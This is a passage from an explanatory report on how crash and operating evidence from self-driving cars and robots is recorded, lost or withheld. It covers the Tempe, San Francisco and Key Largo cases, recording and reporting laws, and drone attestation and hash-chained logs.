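| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Along the left lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
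| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software did not predict that she would cross into the car's path until the last 1.2 seconds. At a normal walking pace, she would have moved more than a metre towards the car's lane each second, so two positions recorded a second apart would have shown her movement however the software classified her. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes.

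When the software finally detected the emergency, it held back braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in case of a false alarm, and did not alert the operator during that second. The car could not have stopped in time within the software's braking limits anyway. Braking could increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching the maximum of 7 would have taken 1.4 seconds. Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving.

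Investigators could reconstruct all this because the test car recorded far more than an ordinary car does. Uber gave the NTSB data from the whole 39 minutes on public roads and a playback of what the sensors detected. Even so, the operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and a slight communication delay leaves it unclear whether the car had begun its planned slowdown by then.

The video made the crash look harder to avoid than it probably was, because the pedestrian becomes visible on it only about two seconds before the collision. Four days after the crash, police drove the same car towards the spot under the same lighting, with an officer in dark clothing standing in for the pedestrian. The driver could see the officer from 194 metres away, a distance the car would have taken almost ten seconds to cover at its speed on the night of the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive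 operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

### San Francisco: a person under the car and a video cut short

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her at 18.6 miles an hour, according to Smart Cities Dive. The robotaxi stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet while she was trapped underneath, according to Luu's notes on the report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. She survived with serious injuries.

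The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's part in this. The robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the first collision, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. It then failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position, according to Carrier Management (2024). These errors led it to keep moving when it should have made an emergency stop.

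The car had a suitable fallback, but it chose which fallback to use based on wrong estimates. A simpler rule might have worked better, such as treating a person who disappears beside the car as still there. The software had tracked a person until moments before the impact, so this rule would have given it a reason to stay where it was.

Cruise also gave regulators an incomplete account, which was a separate failure. The company had a 45-second video that showed the dragging, so anyone who watched it to the end could see what the car had failed to recognise. According to Electrek (2024), Cruise said it tried to send regulators the whole video but internet problems cut it short. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise said the department's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning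 after the crash.

Even if a bad connection kept officials from seeing the end of the video, someone could have told them in one sentence what it showed, but nobody did. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024).

The public account of these events is also incomplete. Quinn Emanuel's report came out in January 2024, after a judge at California's utilities regulator had directed Cruise to submit a copy, according to Cruise's filing there. The report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length, but Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that it contains nothing about the internal discussions of General Motors, which was also the law firm's client.

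### Key Largo: a missing file on Tesla's own servers

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

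The best evidence of what the car detected is an "augmented video", which draws Autopilot's detections and planned path over the camera images. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) describes the version the jury saw. In it, the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) away and a pedestrian about 116 feet (35 metres) away, but planned a path straight through where the couple stood. The plaintiffs also said that separate log data would show the radar detecting the parked SUV from more than 350 feet (107 metres).

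A driver like the one in the fog example would need 2.5 seconds to respond to an alert and would then brake at 6 metres per second squared. If the alert came at 170 feet, this driver would still be reacting when the car hit the SUV at full speed, but an alert at 350 feet would leave time to slow to about 40 miles an hour first. An investigator might therefore conclude from the video alone that an alert would have been useless, but reach the opposite conclusion with the radar data.

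The court's order on the missing data, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), describes how the data normally reaches Tesla:

1. The car's computer packs the crash data into a single file, called a snapshot, and transmits it.
2. Tesla's system adds the snapshot to an index under the identifier of the car's Autopilot computer.
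3. The system unpacks the snapshot, distributes its contents across the company's servers and indexes them again under an identifier for the trip.

Electrek (2025), citing the trial transcript in an account openly hostile to Tesla, reports that the car sent its snapshot within about three minutes and then deleted its own copy. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, witnesses called this standard practice for Teslas. The data was still recoverable because the car had only marked its copy for deletion.

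The plaintiffs began asking for the data in May 2023. Tesla found video from the forward cameras and some diagnostic logs, but said that searches under both identifiers turned up no snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. That October a hacker known as greentheonly, working from a forensic copy, found the crucial data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then acknowledged that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

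The plaintiffs believe that Tesla hid the data. Their suspicions go back to about two months after the crash, when a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre and a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data at the time of the inspection. An engineer who managed part of the Autopilot team also testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database.

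Tesla's lawyer told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. In court, he said Tesla would never have thought of hiding the snapshot, because it proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that the relevant data was neither deleted nor corrupted. It also argued that McGee alone caused the crash, because he was overriding the car's cruise control by pressing the accelerator.

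Tesla's argument about motive is only partly convincing, because the same video helped the plaintiffs. It showed that the car had detected an obstacle, and they argued it had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. But Judge Beth Bloom, who reviewed the depositions before the trial, was not persuaded that Tesla had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it. She called the failure negligent and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and evaluating the data.

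In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. On 9 July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting the company. So did the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that also backs Tesla, lists the appeal as pending on its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Tesla's liability is therefore unsettled, although the company has admitted it had the snapshot.

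### Five places where evidence drops out

A vehicle's logs omit whatever its sensors do not detect. In Tempe, the operator told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet and that her personal phone was in her purse. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. The inward-facing camera showed her looking down, but what she was looking at was out of view. Police learned from streaming companies' records, and could not have learned from the car's data, that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

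Other information reaches a sensor, but the vehicle does not store it. The Volvo's factory-fitted control modules kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data from around the impact. This did little harm in Tempe because Uber's equipment had recorded most of the same data for much longer, but an ordinary Volvo would have had no second recorder.

A vehicle may also store only its interpretation of an event. The Volvo's restraint system detected a possible departure from the road 1.7 seconds after the impact and tightened the driver's seat belt, although the car had not left the road. The NTSB attributes the detection to the car's second contact with the pedestrian, which the system interpreted as rough ground. Someone who had only that entry would investigate a road departure. Similarly, Uber's list of classifications contains vehicles, bicycles and unknown objects but no pedestrian, and investigators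 needed the sensor data and video to correct it.

People can fail to find data that is in storage, as happened in Key Largo if Bloom is right. Tesla had a similar problem when it searched for FSD crashes across its whole fleet, because of gaps in its data and labelling. Outsiders can sometimes find traces of the missing data elsewhere. Philip Koopman explained in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that a crashed Tesla "phones home" with some of its operating data. In Key Largo, the confirmation left on the car's computer showed that Tesla's servers had received the snapshot. Such traces may become harder to reach, since greentheonly says that Tesla has tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

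Finally, a company can have the data, know what it shows and not disclose it. Regulators did not learn about the dragging in San Francisco from Cruise at that first meeting, although the video existed. If the Key Largo plaintiffs are right about Tesla's intentions, their case is another example. Better sensors or larger disks would not help in either case, and a tamper-proof log protects only the data already in it.

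### Why a recorder has to select

It might seem that a vehicle could avoid several of these problems by storing everything. Suppose it has eight colour cameras, each producing 30 images a second at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with three bytes for each pixel. Without compression, an hour of video takes up

8 × 1,920 × 1,080 × 3 × 30 × 3,600 ≈ 5.4 × 10¹² bytes

or about 5.4 terabytes. A fleet of 3,000 such cars, each driving ten hours a day, would produce more than 160,000 terabytes a day. That leaves out lidar, radar and the software's internal estimates. Uber's test car had ten cameras, a lidar and eight radars.

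Compressing the video to a hundredth of its size would reduce an hour of it to 54 gigabytes, which one car could easily store. But compression at that level discards detail. Faint shapes in dark parts of an image are often among the first details lost, and those shapes may be the evidence in a crash like the one in Tempe.

Sending the data is harder than storing it. Half a minute of the uncompressed video is about 45 gigabytes, which would take five hours to send over a mobile connection of 20 megabits per second. The Key Largo snapshot reached Tesla in three minutes, and in that time the same connection could send only 0.45 gigabytes. A file that must be sent quickly from a wrecked car can therefore contain only a small part of what the sensors produced.

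Many vehicles therefore overwrite their recent data continuously and save it only when something triggers the recorder, so the choice of trigger determines which events leave evidence. The Key Largo file, for example, had "airbag-deployment" in its name. In Tempe the airbags did not deploy, and 0.7 seconds after the impact the car had slowed only from 39 to 37 miles an hour. The Volvo's restraint system counted a slowdown as sudden only if the car lost 7 miles an hour within a second. A recorder triggered only by airbag deployment or a slowdown that sudden would have saved nothing when the car hit the pedestrian.

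A trigger is itself a monitor, so it misses some events, and like Tesla's camera detector it leaves no entry when it does. Laws can require vehicles to record certain data, but someone still has to choose which data and which triggers. One partial remedy is to save randomly chosen minutes as well. A 1 per cent sample would include only about one in a hundred of the events that the triggers missed, but in a large fleet that may be enough to reveal that the triggers are missing a common kind of event.

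### What replaying a log can show

Engineers often test new software by feeding it the sensor data from an old crash. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber did this with the Tempe data. A version from September 2018 classified the pedestrian correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. Uber reported that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before that time.

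The replay is useful evidence about perception, because the car's position would match the recording until the new software braked. But the test favours the new software, since Uber's engineers already knew about this crash when they made the changes. The replay also doesn't measure how often the new version would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic. Uber said false alarms had not increased, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour.

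The recording becomes less valid from the moment the new software acts differently. If the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it is 1.5 metres behind its recorded position after one second, 6 metres after two and 13.5 metres after three. The recorded images still show it approaching the pedestrian as if it had never slowed down. The pedestrian might also have stopped, hurried or turned back if the car had been braking hard, since the video shows her looking towards it about a second before the impact.

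The problem extends beyond crashes. A log records the situations the old software got the vehicle into, and new software will get it into others. For example, Waymo's recordings of cars driving past stopped school buses cannot show what the drivers behind would have done if those cars had waited. More recordings of the old software will not show this either if it never waited in that situation.

Simulated road users can react to whatever the new software does. The car and the pedestrian both move according to a model, and engineers can run the encounter many times with different behaviour. After the Tempe crash, Volvo used a simpler simulation to estimate what its own emergency braking would have done, testing 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and crossing angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

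Those results depend on the simulated pedestrian's behaviour. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked ideally and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. In the 17 successful runs, the car missed her because it slowed down and she kept walking until she was out of its way. If she had stopped in front of it, some of those runs might have ended in a collision.

A more realistic model could let her stop, but engineers would have to estimate how likely that was, probably from recordings of other pedestrians. Few of those pedestrians were pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night towards a car that was braking late. Simulated people are therefore likely to be least reliable in the rare situations that engineers most need to test. Engineers could rely less on any one guess by trying a wide range of reactions and reporting the worst result, but the test would still cover only the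 reactions they thought to include.

Engineers eventually have to test the new software around real people, and they can limit the harm if the simulation was wrong. When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 9 metres from 25 miles an hour, but needs about 28 metres from 44 miles an hour, the speed at which the test car approached the pedestrian in Tempe.

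## Laws that require robots to keep records

Uber chose what its test car in Tempe would record. Legislators and regulators now decide part of what must be recorded. Some of their rules require a recorder inside the machine, and others require the maker to report what it learns. The rules cover cars much better than other robots.

### Recorders inside the car

The oldest type is the event data recorder, or crash recorder, which UN Regulation 160 standardises. It saves a record when the car's speed changes by more than 8 kilometres an hour within 150 milliseconds or when an airbag fires. The record covers about five seconds before the impact and includes speed, braking, accelerator position and seat belt use. It contains no images and no list of what the car detected. The European Union's published text of the regulation also requires the recorder to note when a sensor it relies on has failed,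 but this would not reveal that a working sensor had missed an object such as a pane of glass.

Crash recorders were designed for human drivers, so automated cars also need a "data storage system for automated driving", which records whether the person or the software was in control. UN Regulation 157, reproduced by MarkLines, requires one in cars that can keep their lane on a motorway without supervision. The system logs when the automation switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, begins a fallback, suffers a severe failure or detects a collision. Each entry includes the type of event, the reason where relevant, and the date and time to the nearest second. UN experts agreed that the system's main purpose was to monitor safety and identify when the automation was in control, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes regulatory documents.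 Courts can use the data to decide liability, although the experts did not design the system for that purpose.

A newer text, UN Regulation 185, covers automated driving in general. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, which the drafters moved into an annex of the regulation, describes a storage system with two parts. One logs events such as activation, leaving the operating domain and fallbacks. The other saves continuous data on the car's motion and sensors around a trigger such as a collision. It must save images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the Tempe crash, seven seconds would have covered the time from the radar's first detection of the pedestrian to the impact.

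Regulation 185 is not yet in force, although UN News (2026) reported the adoption of the new rules in June. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, and it becomes law for the countries concerned unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. A parallel "global technical regulation" serves countries that use a different approval system, including the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that this regulation does not bind a country until that country puts it into national law.

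China's mandatory recorder standard for automated vehicles, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. Like the new UN system, it requires time-stamped records of events and longer recordings around more serious ones. China is also preparing a broader regulation on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told UN experts that the regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions.

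### What makers have to report

The main American rule, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires named companies to report a crash if automation was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, but does not require cars to record anything. The order covers both driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's FSD and fully automated ones such as Waymo's.

A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For fully automated cars, a crash after which any vehicle needs towing also counts. The company must include less serious crashes of these cars in a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated car struck something. The company does not have to report a driver-assistance crash that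 meets none of the five-day criteria, even if it wrecks a car.

The five days start when the company has "notice", which includes an unverified allegation in a lawsuit or news story. This is a sensible way to get early reports, but it doesn't cover crashes that nobody brings to the company's attention. The company must report the car's movement before the crash, the damage and injuries, whether the car was in its operating domain, and what data is available, and include a written account. If it lacks any of this information, it must explain why. The penalty for late or false answers is up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

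Only companies on NHTSA's list have to report, and the list had 106 companies in May 2026. The order also defines a motor vehicle as one made primarily for public roads, so it probably doesn't cover a pavement delivery robot that breaks a bus shelter.

Regulation 185 would make makers more responsible for finding problems. It relies more on the maker's safety management, written safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Makers would have to monitor their cars continuously and report on their performance. The accompanying guidance includes templates for short-term and periodic reports (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already requires makers of fully automated vehicles to report in-service data to authorities.

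### Rules for arms and mobile machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets the most specific record-keeping duties for robots that are not road vehicles. If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy, its software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. For machinery generally, a log of interventions in the safety software and of the versions uploaded after sale must remain available for five years after each upload.

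These duties concern safety software, which may be only a small part of a robot. For example, a learned policy might move a factory arm while a conventional safety filter limits the arm's speed near people. The maker could argue that the policy's choices need no record because the filter performs the safety function. The regulation also doesn't define "self-evolving", so makers and regulators could disagree about whether the term covers a neural network that stopped learning before the robot was sold.

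The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to automatically log events that help to identify risks and to monitor the system after sale, but it leaves most of the choice of events to the maker. The maker must also run a monitoring plan and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. AI in a machine counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine needs an outside assessment. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties apply to such machines from August 2027. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay this until August 2028. Robot makers do not have to comply yet under either date. The logging duties do not cover road vehicles, which the Act leaves to vehicle law.

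The table compares how long records last and who may read them under five of the rules.

| Rule | How long the record lasts | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| UN crash recorder, as used in the EU | Until a later event overwrites it, but airbag records are locked | National authorities, for accident research |
| UN lane-keeping storage system | Until new entries replace the oldest | Whoever national law allows |
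| US Standing General Order (runs to April 2028) | No period set for data in the car | NHTSA, and the public with redactions |
| EU Machinery Regulation | One year for safety decisions, five for software versions | National authorities, on a reasoned request |
| EU AI Act | At least six months | The maker or user holding the logs, and authorities on request |

### A near miss on a motorway

Suppose a car is driving itself at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour) when a van travelling at 15 metres per second cuts in 10 metres ahead. The car reacts after 0.1 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The gap shrinks by 1 metre before the brakes act and by another 10²/(2 × 6) = 8.3 metres before the speeds match, leaving 0.7 metres. Nobody is hurt, and the car continues without prompting the driver to take over.

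The crash recorder saves nothing because the braking changes the car's speed by only 0.9 metres per second, or about 3 kilometres an hour, in 150 milliseconds, and the threshold is 8 kilometres an hour. To reach it, the car would have to brake at almost 15 metres per second squared, about one and a half times the acceleration of gravity. Ordinary tyres cannot do that, so braking alone will never trigger the recorder.

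Regulation 157, which covers lane-keeping systems, treats any braking demand above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre, so the storage system logs when the manoeuvre starts and ends. An investigator could learn from this log that the car braked hard for about two seconds, but not that there was a van or how close it came.

Under Regulation 185, whether the system keeps the images depends on the trigger. The car did not collide, leave its operating domain or start a fallback, so a system triggered only by those events would not keep them. A trigger based on time to collision would record the encounter with the van, since a car ten metres away and closing at ten metres per second is one second from impact. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, the European Commission proposed such a trigger in November 2025, and associations of carmakers and suppliers filed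 their own position on it. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, lists near misses among the events that a good dataset should explain, and describes defining that dataset as a challenge.

The maker's own monitoring might also detect the event. Whether the maker then reports it to the authorities depends on the thresholds for a reportable occurrence, which the draft guidance discusses, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). China's recorder may also record the event if the car's software classifies the van as a collision risk.

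The American order requires no report here, because it defines a crash as involving a physical impact. The impact need not involve the automated car, though. If the driver behind braked late and hit another vehicle, and someone alleged that the automated car's braking had contributed, the company might have to report that crash. The order also did little to reveal the school bus violations in Austin, because a Waymo car that passed children without touching anyone had not crashed under this definition.

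If a mobile robot in a warehouse had a similar near miss with a worker, the Machinery Regulation could require a better record than any of the car rules. From January 2027, a self-evolving safety system that decided to brake would have to keep data on that decision for a year. But if the safety system never detected the worker and the robot missed them by luck, there might be no decision to record.

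### An ethical black box

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder to store sensor data and relevant internal states continuously, without needing a trigger. In 2022, they and their colleagues published a draft standard for social robots that includes fields for what the robot senses, its movements, its decisions and the reasons for them.

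Continuous recording matters most when a robot causes harm by failing to act. Suppose a companion robot fails to call for help when an elderly resident falls. The robot has not hit anything or braked, and its software may not have detected an emergency, so a recorder that saves data only when triggered may save nothing. A continuous record could show whether the microphone picked up a cry, whether the software classified it as sound from the television, and whether the robot tried to place a call.

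A record of decisions would also have helped in the school bus incidents. Time-stamped entries could show that a Waymo car was driving itself, and images could show the bus, but neither would show that the software had wrongly predicted that the car was in the way.

A "reason" is harder to record when a neural network turns images directly into motions. Such a network may have no discrete decision to log, and a language model added to explain each motion may give plausible but wrong explanations. For these robots, a more reliable record would contain the command the policy issued, any change the safety filter made, the monitors' scores and the software version. An investigator could then rerun the same network on the saved inputs and vary them to see what changes its output.

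### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

The privacy objection is strongest against the ethical black box. The companion robot can't record the fall without also recording the resident dressing, arguing with relatives and talking to a doctor. Visitors have not agreed to be recorded. Police, insurers or family members may later want the recordings for purposes unrelated to the robot's safety.

Crash recorders avoid most of this problem by storing a few seconds of numerical data. European Union rules also require makers to protect the data against manipulation and to allow it to be anonymised. An investigator who reads the recorder in a wrecked car already knows which crash it belongs to, so leaving out the driver's identity loses little useful information. Images are harder to anonymise without losing evidence. Blurring a pedestrian's face protects her privacy, but it may hide where she was looking,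 which helps show whether she had noticed the car.

For a home robot, a reasonable compromise would be to keep the full recording encrypted on the robot for a day or two, then overwrite it unless the resident or an investigator asks to save it. A request within that time would preserve the evidence of a fall, but the recording would be gone if nobody noticed the harm until a week later. The compromise would also need a rule for residents who cannot make the request themselves.

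Cost is a weaker objection to recording than to reporting, because the images around a trigger need little storage. The eight cameras in the earlier example produce 54 gigabytes of compressed images an hour, so the 14 seconds around a trigger take up about 0.2 gigabytes. A car could store a thousand such events in 210 gigabytes.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year filing 9,574 reports, or about two hours per report. The agency declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra burden. That is a fair objection to reporting each near miss individually. If fully automated cars had 50 near misses for each of the 5,425 crashes NHTSA expects them to report in a year, those reports would take companies more than 540,000 extra hours at two hours each.

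Monthly totals would take much less work. If each of the 67 companies that NHTSA expects to report such crashes spent two hours a month counting emergency braking events, total reporting time would rise by about 1,600 hours a year, or 8 per cent, not including the work of setting up the software. The agency also declined to collect total mileage because it considers the order an early-warning system, not a way to compare companies. But without mileage, nobody can convert a count of near misses into a rate per mile.

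Trade secrets can justify limiting who reads a record, but not failing to keep one. Under the American order, NHTSA receives the full report, and companies may ask it to withhold only three fields from the public: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operating domain, and the written account. Those fields are among the most useful to an outside researcher. A software version number or detailed account could reveal something to a competitor, but it is hard to see what a competitor would gain from a "yes" or "no" about the operating domain.

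According to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026), several state agencies, and others commented on the reports' public availability or accuracy. The agency promised to keep reviewing whether it could release more of the redacted information. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, asked for five business days to file urgent reports instead of five calendar days, and NHTSA refused.

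Other commenters asked for independent verification of the reports and suggested measures such as cryptographic audit ledgers. NHTSA replied that such design standards were outside the scope of a reporting rule and that verification would delay urgent information. Instead, the agency compares companies' reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, which works best when someone outside the company saw what happened.

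## Proving which software a drone ran and which data it received

Regulators can compare a carmaker's reports with police reports and news stories, but a delivery drone may fly its whole route without a witness. If it drops a parcel on a road, nearly all the evidence comes from the drone, and anyone who broke into its software may have changed that evidence. Attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about which software it is running or has run, is meant to address this problem.

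### The parts of an attestation

Before a flight, the drone's operator might want to confirm that nobody has replaced its software. Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues (2024), in *TRACES*, describe the usual exchange, which relies on four things:

1. Protected hardware. Part of the drone's processor holds a secret key and a small trusted program, and the flight software can neither read nor change them.
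2. Measured software. The trusted program computes a hash of the flight software, a short code that in practice changes if anyone alters even one instruction.
3. A signed report. The trusted program uses the key to sign a report containing the hash.
4. A fresh challenge. The report also covers a number that the operator has just sent and has never used before, so an attacker cannot reuse last week's report.

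The operator checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the hash with the approved software's hash. A match shows that the approved software was installed at that moment.

A correct hash does not show that the software then ran as intended, because an attacker can divert a program without changing it. When a program calls a subroutine, it stores in memory the address where it should resume afterwards. If it then copies an overlong message into memory without checking the length, the message can overwrite that address and send the program somewhere else. In Caulfield and colleagues' example, a program should run one of two functions, depending on an authorisation check, but the altered address makes it run both. The hash is still correct because the program's instructions have not changed.

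### Attesting a whole flight

*ARI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extended attestation to an entire mission, using an aircraft's flight recorder as its model. It assumed that an attacker could exploit bugs in the flight software to divert its execution, change its data or disturb its timing, but could not tamper with the protected hardware, the clock or the recording instructions it adds to the software.

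In one of their staged attacks, a drone read a malformed waypoint from its storage. The waypoint diverted the program from the routine that reads waypoints to the one that switches off the motors.

A record of every jump the program makes would reveal this, but ArduCopter, the open-source flight software they used, makes more than 3.1 million a second. Recording them all by existing methods added 522 per cent to the running time, enough to stop the drone from flying. ARI therefore divides the software into isolated compartments, and the developer marks some as critical, such as the controller that keeps the drone level. It records:

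- each move from one compartment to another, with the time
- the path the program takes inside critical compartments
- the values of chosen variables, such as a controller's settings.

A separate task in the protected hardware signs these records in batches and stores them. The operator often collects them after the flight. A verifier then retraces the recorded path through a copy of the program, checking that the program allows each jump and that the values and times are within their expected ranges. The waypoint attack left a record of a jump to the motor routine that does not occur in a normal flight. Verifying an hour's flight took at most about ten minutes.

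On a real quadcopter, ARI made each of 22 tasks take 4 to 30 per cent longer. Every task's average running time stayed within its time limit, but an occasional run could still exceed it. In simulation, the average overhead was 7 to 17 per cent for the drone and 10 to 15 per cent for a wheeled rover, depending on how the developer divided the software.

The log does not record paths inside the other compartments, so the isolation between compartments has to work. The evidence may also come too late to prevent a crash, because a verifier who reads the log after landing can only explain why the motors stopped.

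### Getting the evidence out in time

A compromised drone might also withhold its log. The operator would suspect an attack but couldn't find the bug behind it without the log. In TRACES, the protected hardware takes control whenever the log is full, a timer runs out or the program ends. It sends a signed report and keeps control until the verifier answers. If the verifier finds an attack, it can trigger a repair, such as erasing the compromised program.

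Caulfield and colleagues tested this on a microcontroller board running small programs, such as one that reads a temperature sensor. Pausing such programs does little harm, but a drone cannot wait like that. ArduCopter's fastest control loop runs 400 times a second, so waiting a tenth of a second for an answer would skip 40 cycles.

*Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2026) reduces the waiting by splitting the log's memory in two. The program fills one half while a dedicated link transmits the other. Assuming a tenth of a second for each message and reply, an earlier design that waits for every answer ran 49 to 71 per cent longer than attestation that does not guarantee delivery. The new design ran 16 to 23 per cent longer with the larger of two memory sizes. It needs new processor hardware, and the program still stops if both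 halves fill up before an answer arrives, so the control program on a drone that flew out of radio range would eventually stop.

Other recent work does more of the checking on board. *ARTO* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines quick checks on the vehicle with a fuller check by a remote verifier, and reports that the overhead stayed within real-time limits on the autopilots tested. *RunPBA* (2025) uses security features of existing processors to reduce the overhead of attestation. The common response to a detected attack is to crash the program, which is dangerous for an aircraft. *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Li, Wang and Zhang) presents a method for recovering from the attack instead.

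Evidence can also be genuine but too old to use. In *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) study an emergency vehicle that asks a roadside computer for a green light. The computer measures its own software at intervals, and the latest measurement must be recent when the computer decides. At 20 metres per second, a vehicle 300 metres away arrives in 15 seconds, so the decision can take at most 15 seconds, and the team applied the same limit to the age of the measurement. If the computer decides in one second but its last measurement is 20 seconds old, it must refuse the request, even though the signature is valid and nobody has tampered with anything.

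With simulated traffic and delays measured on real security hardware, the evidence was usable in about three-quarters of the situations considered. Every refusal was due to old evidence rather than a late decision. This is partly because the same limit applied to both, so any late decision also rested on evidence that was too old. Measuring more often would help without new hardware. A fresh challenge for each request would solve the problem of age, but the measurement would then have to fit into the same 15 seconds.

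For robots with learned policies, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) also need checking. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that a vision-language-action model's weights usually load after the robot starts up, so a check at startup misses them. A record of jumps would probably miss them too, since a network runs much the same instructions whatever its weights. Large networks also tend to run on graphics processors, which ARI does not cover. *WarpGuard* (2026) is a step towards attesting both CPUs and graphics processors. A hash of the weights can establish which model the robot used, but not how its makers trained it.

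### Linking the entries of a log

Attestation covers the software, but the drone's log also needs protection after the software has written it. A common method is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(i, hᵢ₋₁, uᵢ)

where uᵢ is the content of entry i and H is the hash function. The table shows a log from a drone that is about to land, with short invented codes in place of real hashes.

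| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Landing area clear | none | 7f3a |
| 2 | Person in landing area | 7f3a | c912 |
| 3 | Descent continues | c912 | 04be |

If someone changes entry 2 to "Landing area clear", its hash becomes, say, 5d60, which no longer matches the stored c912. The forger can replace c912 with 5d60, but entry 3 still contains c912 as its previous hash. Replacing it there too changes the hash of entry 3 from 04be to e177. The chain is then consistent again, so only someone who kept the original final hash, 04be, can detect the forgery.

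The final hash must therefore be stored where the forger cannot reach it. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) describe their company's signed ledger for software agents. They concede that an operator with access to both the database and the signing system could rewrite the history and sign it again, although anyone with an earlier copy could prove that it had been changed.

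A car could send a regulator a hash of its crash data after every crash, even over a poor connection, because a hash made with SHA-256, a standard function, takes up only 32 bytes. In the Key Largo case, such a hash would have shown from the start that the crash data existed, though not that Tesla had received it.

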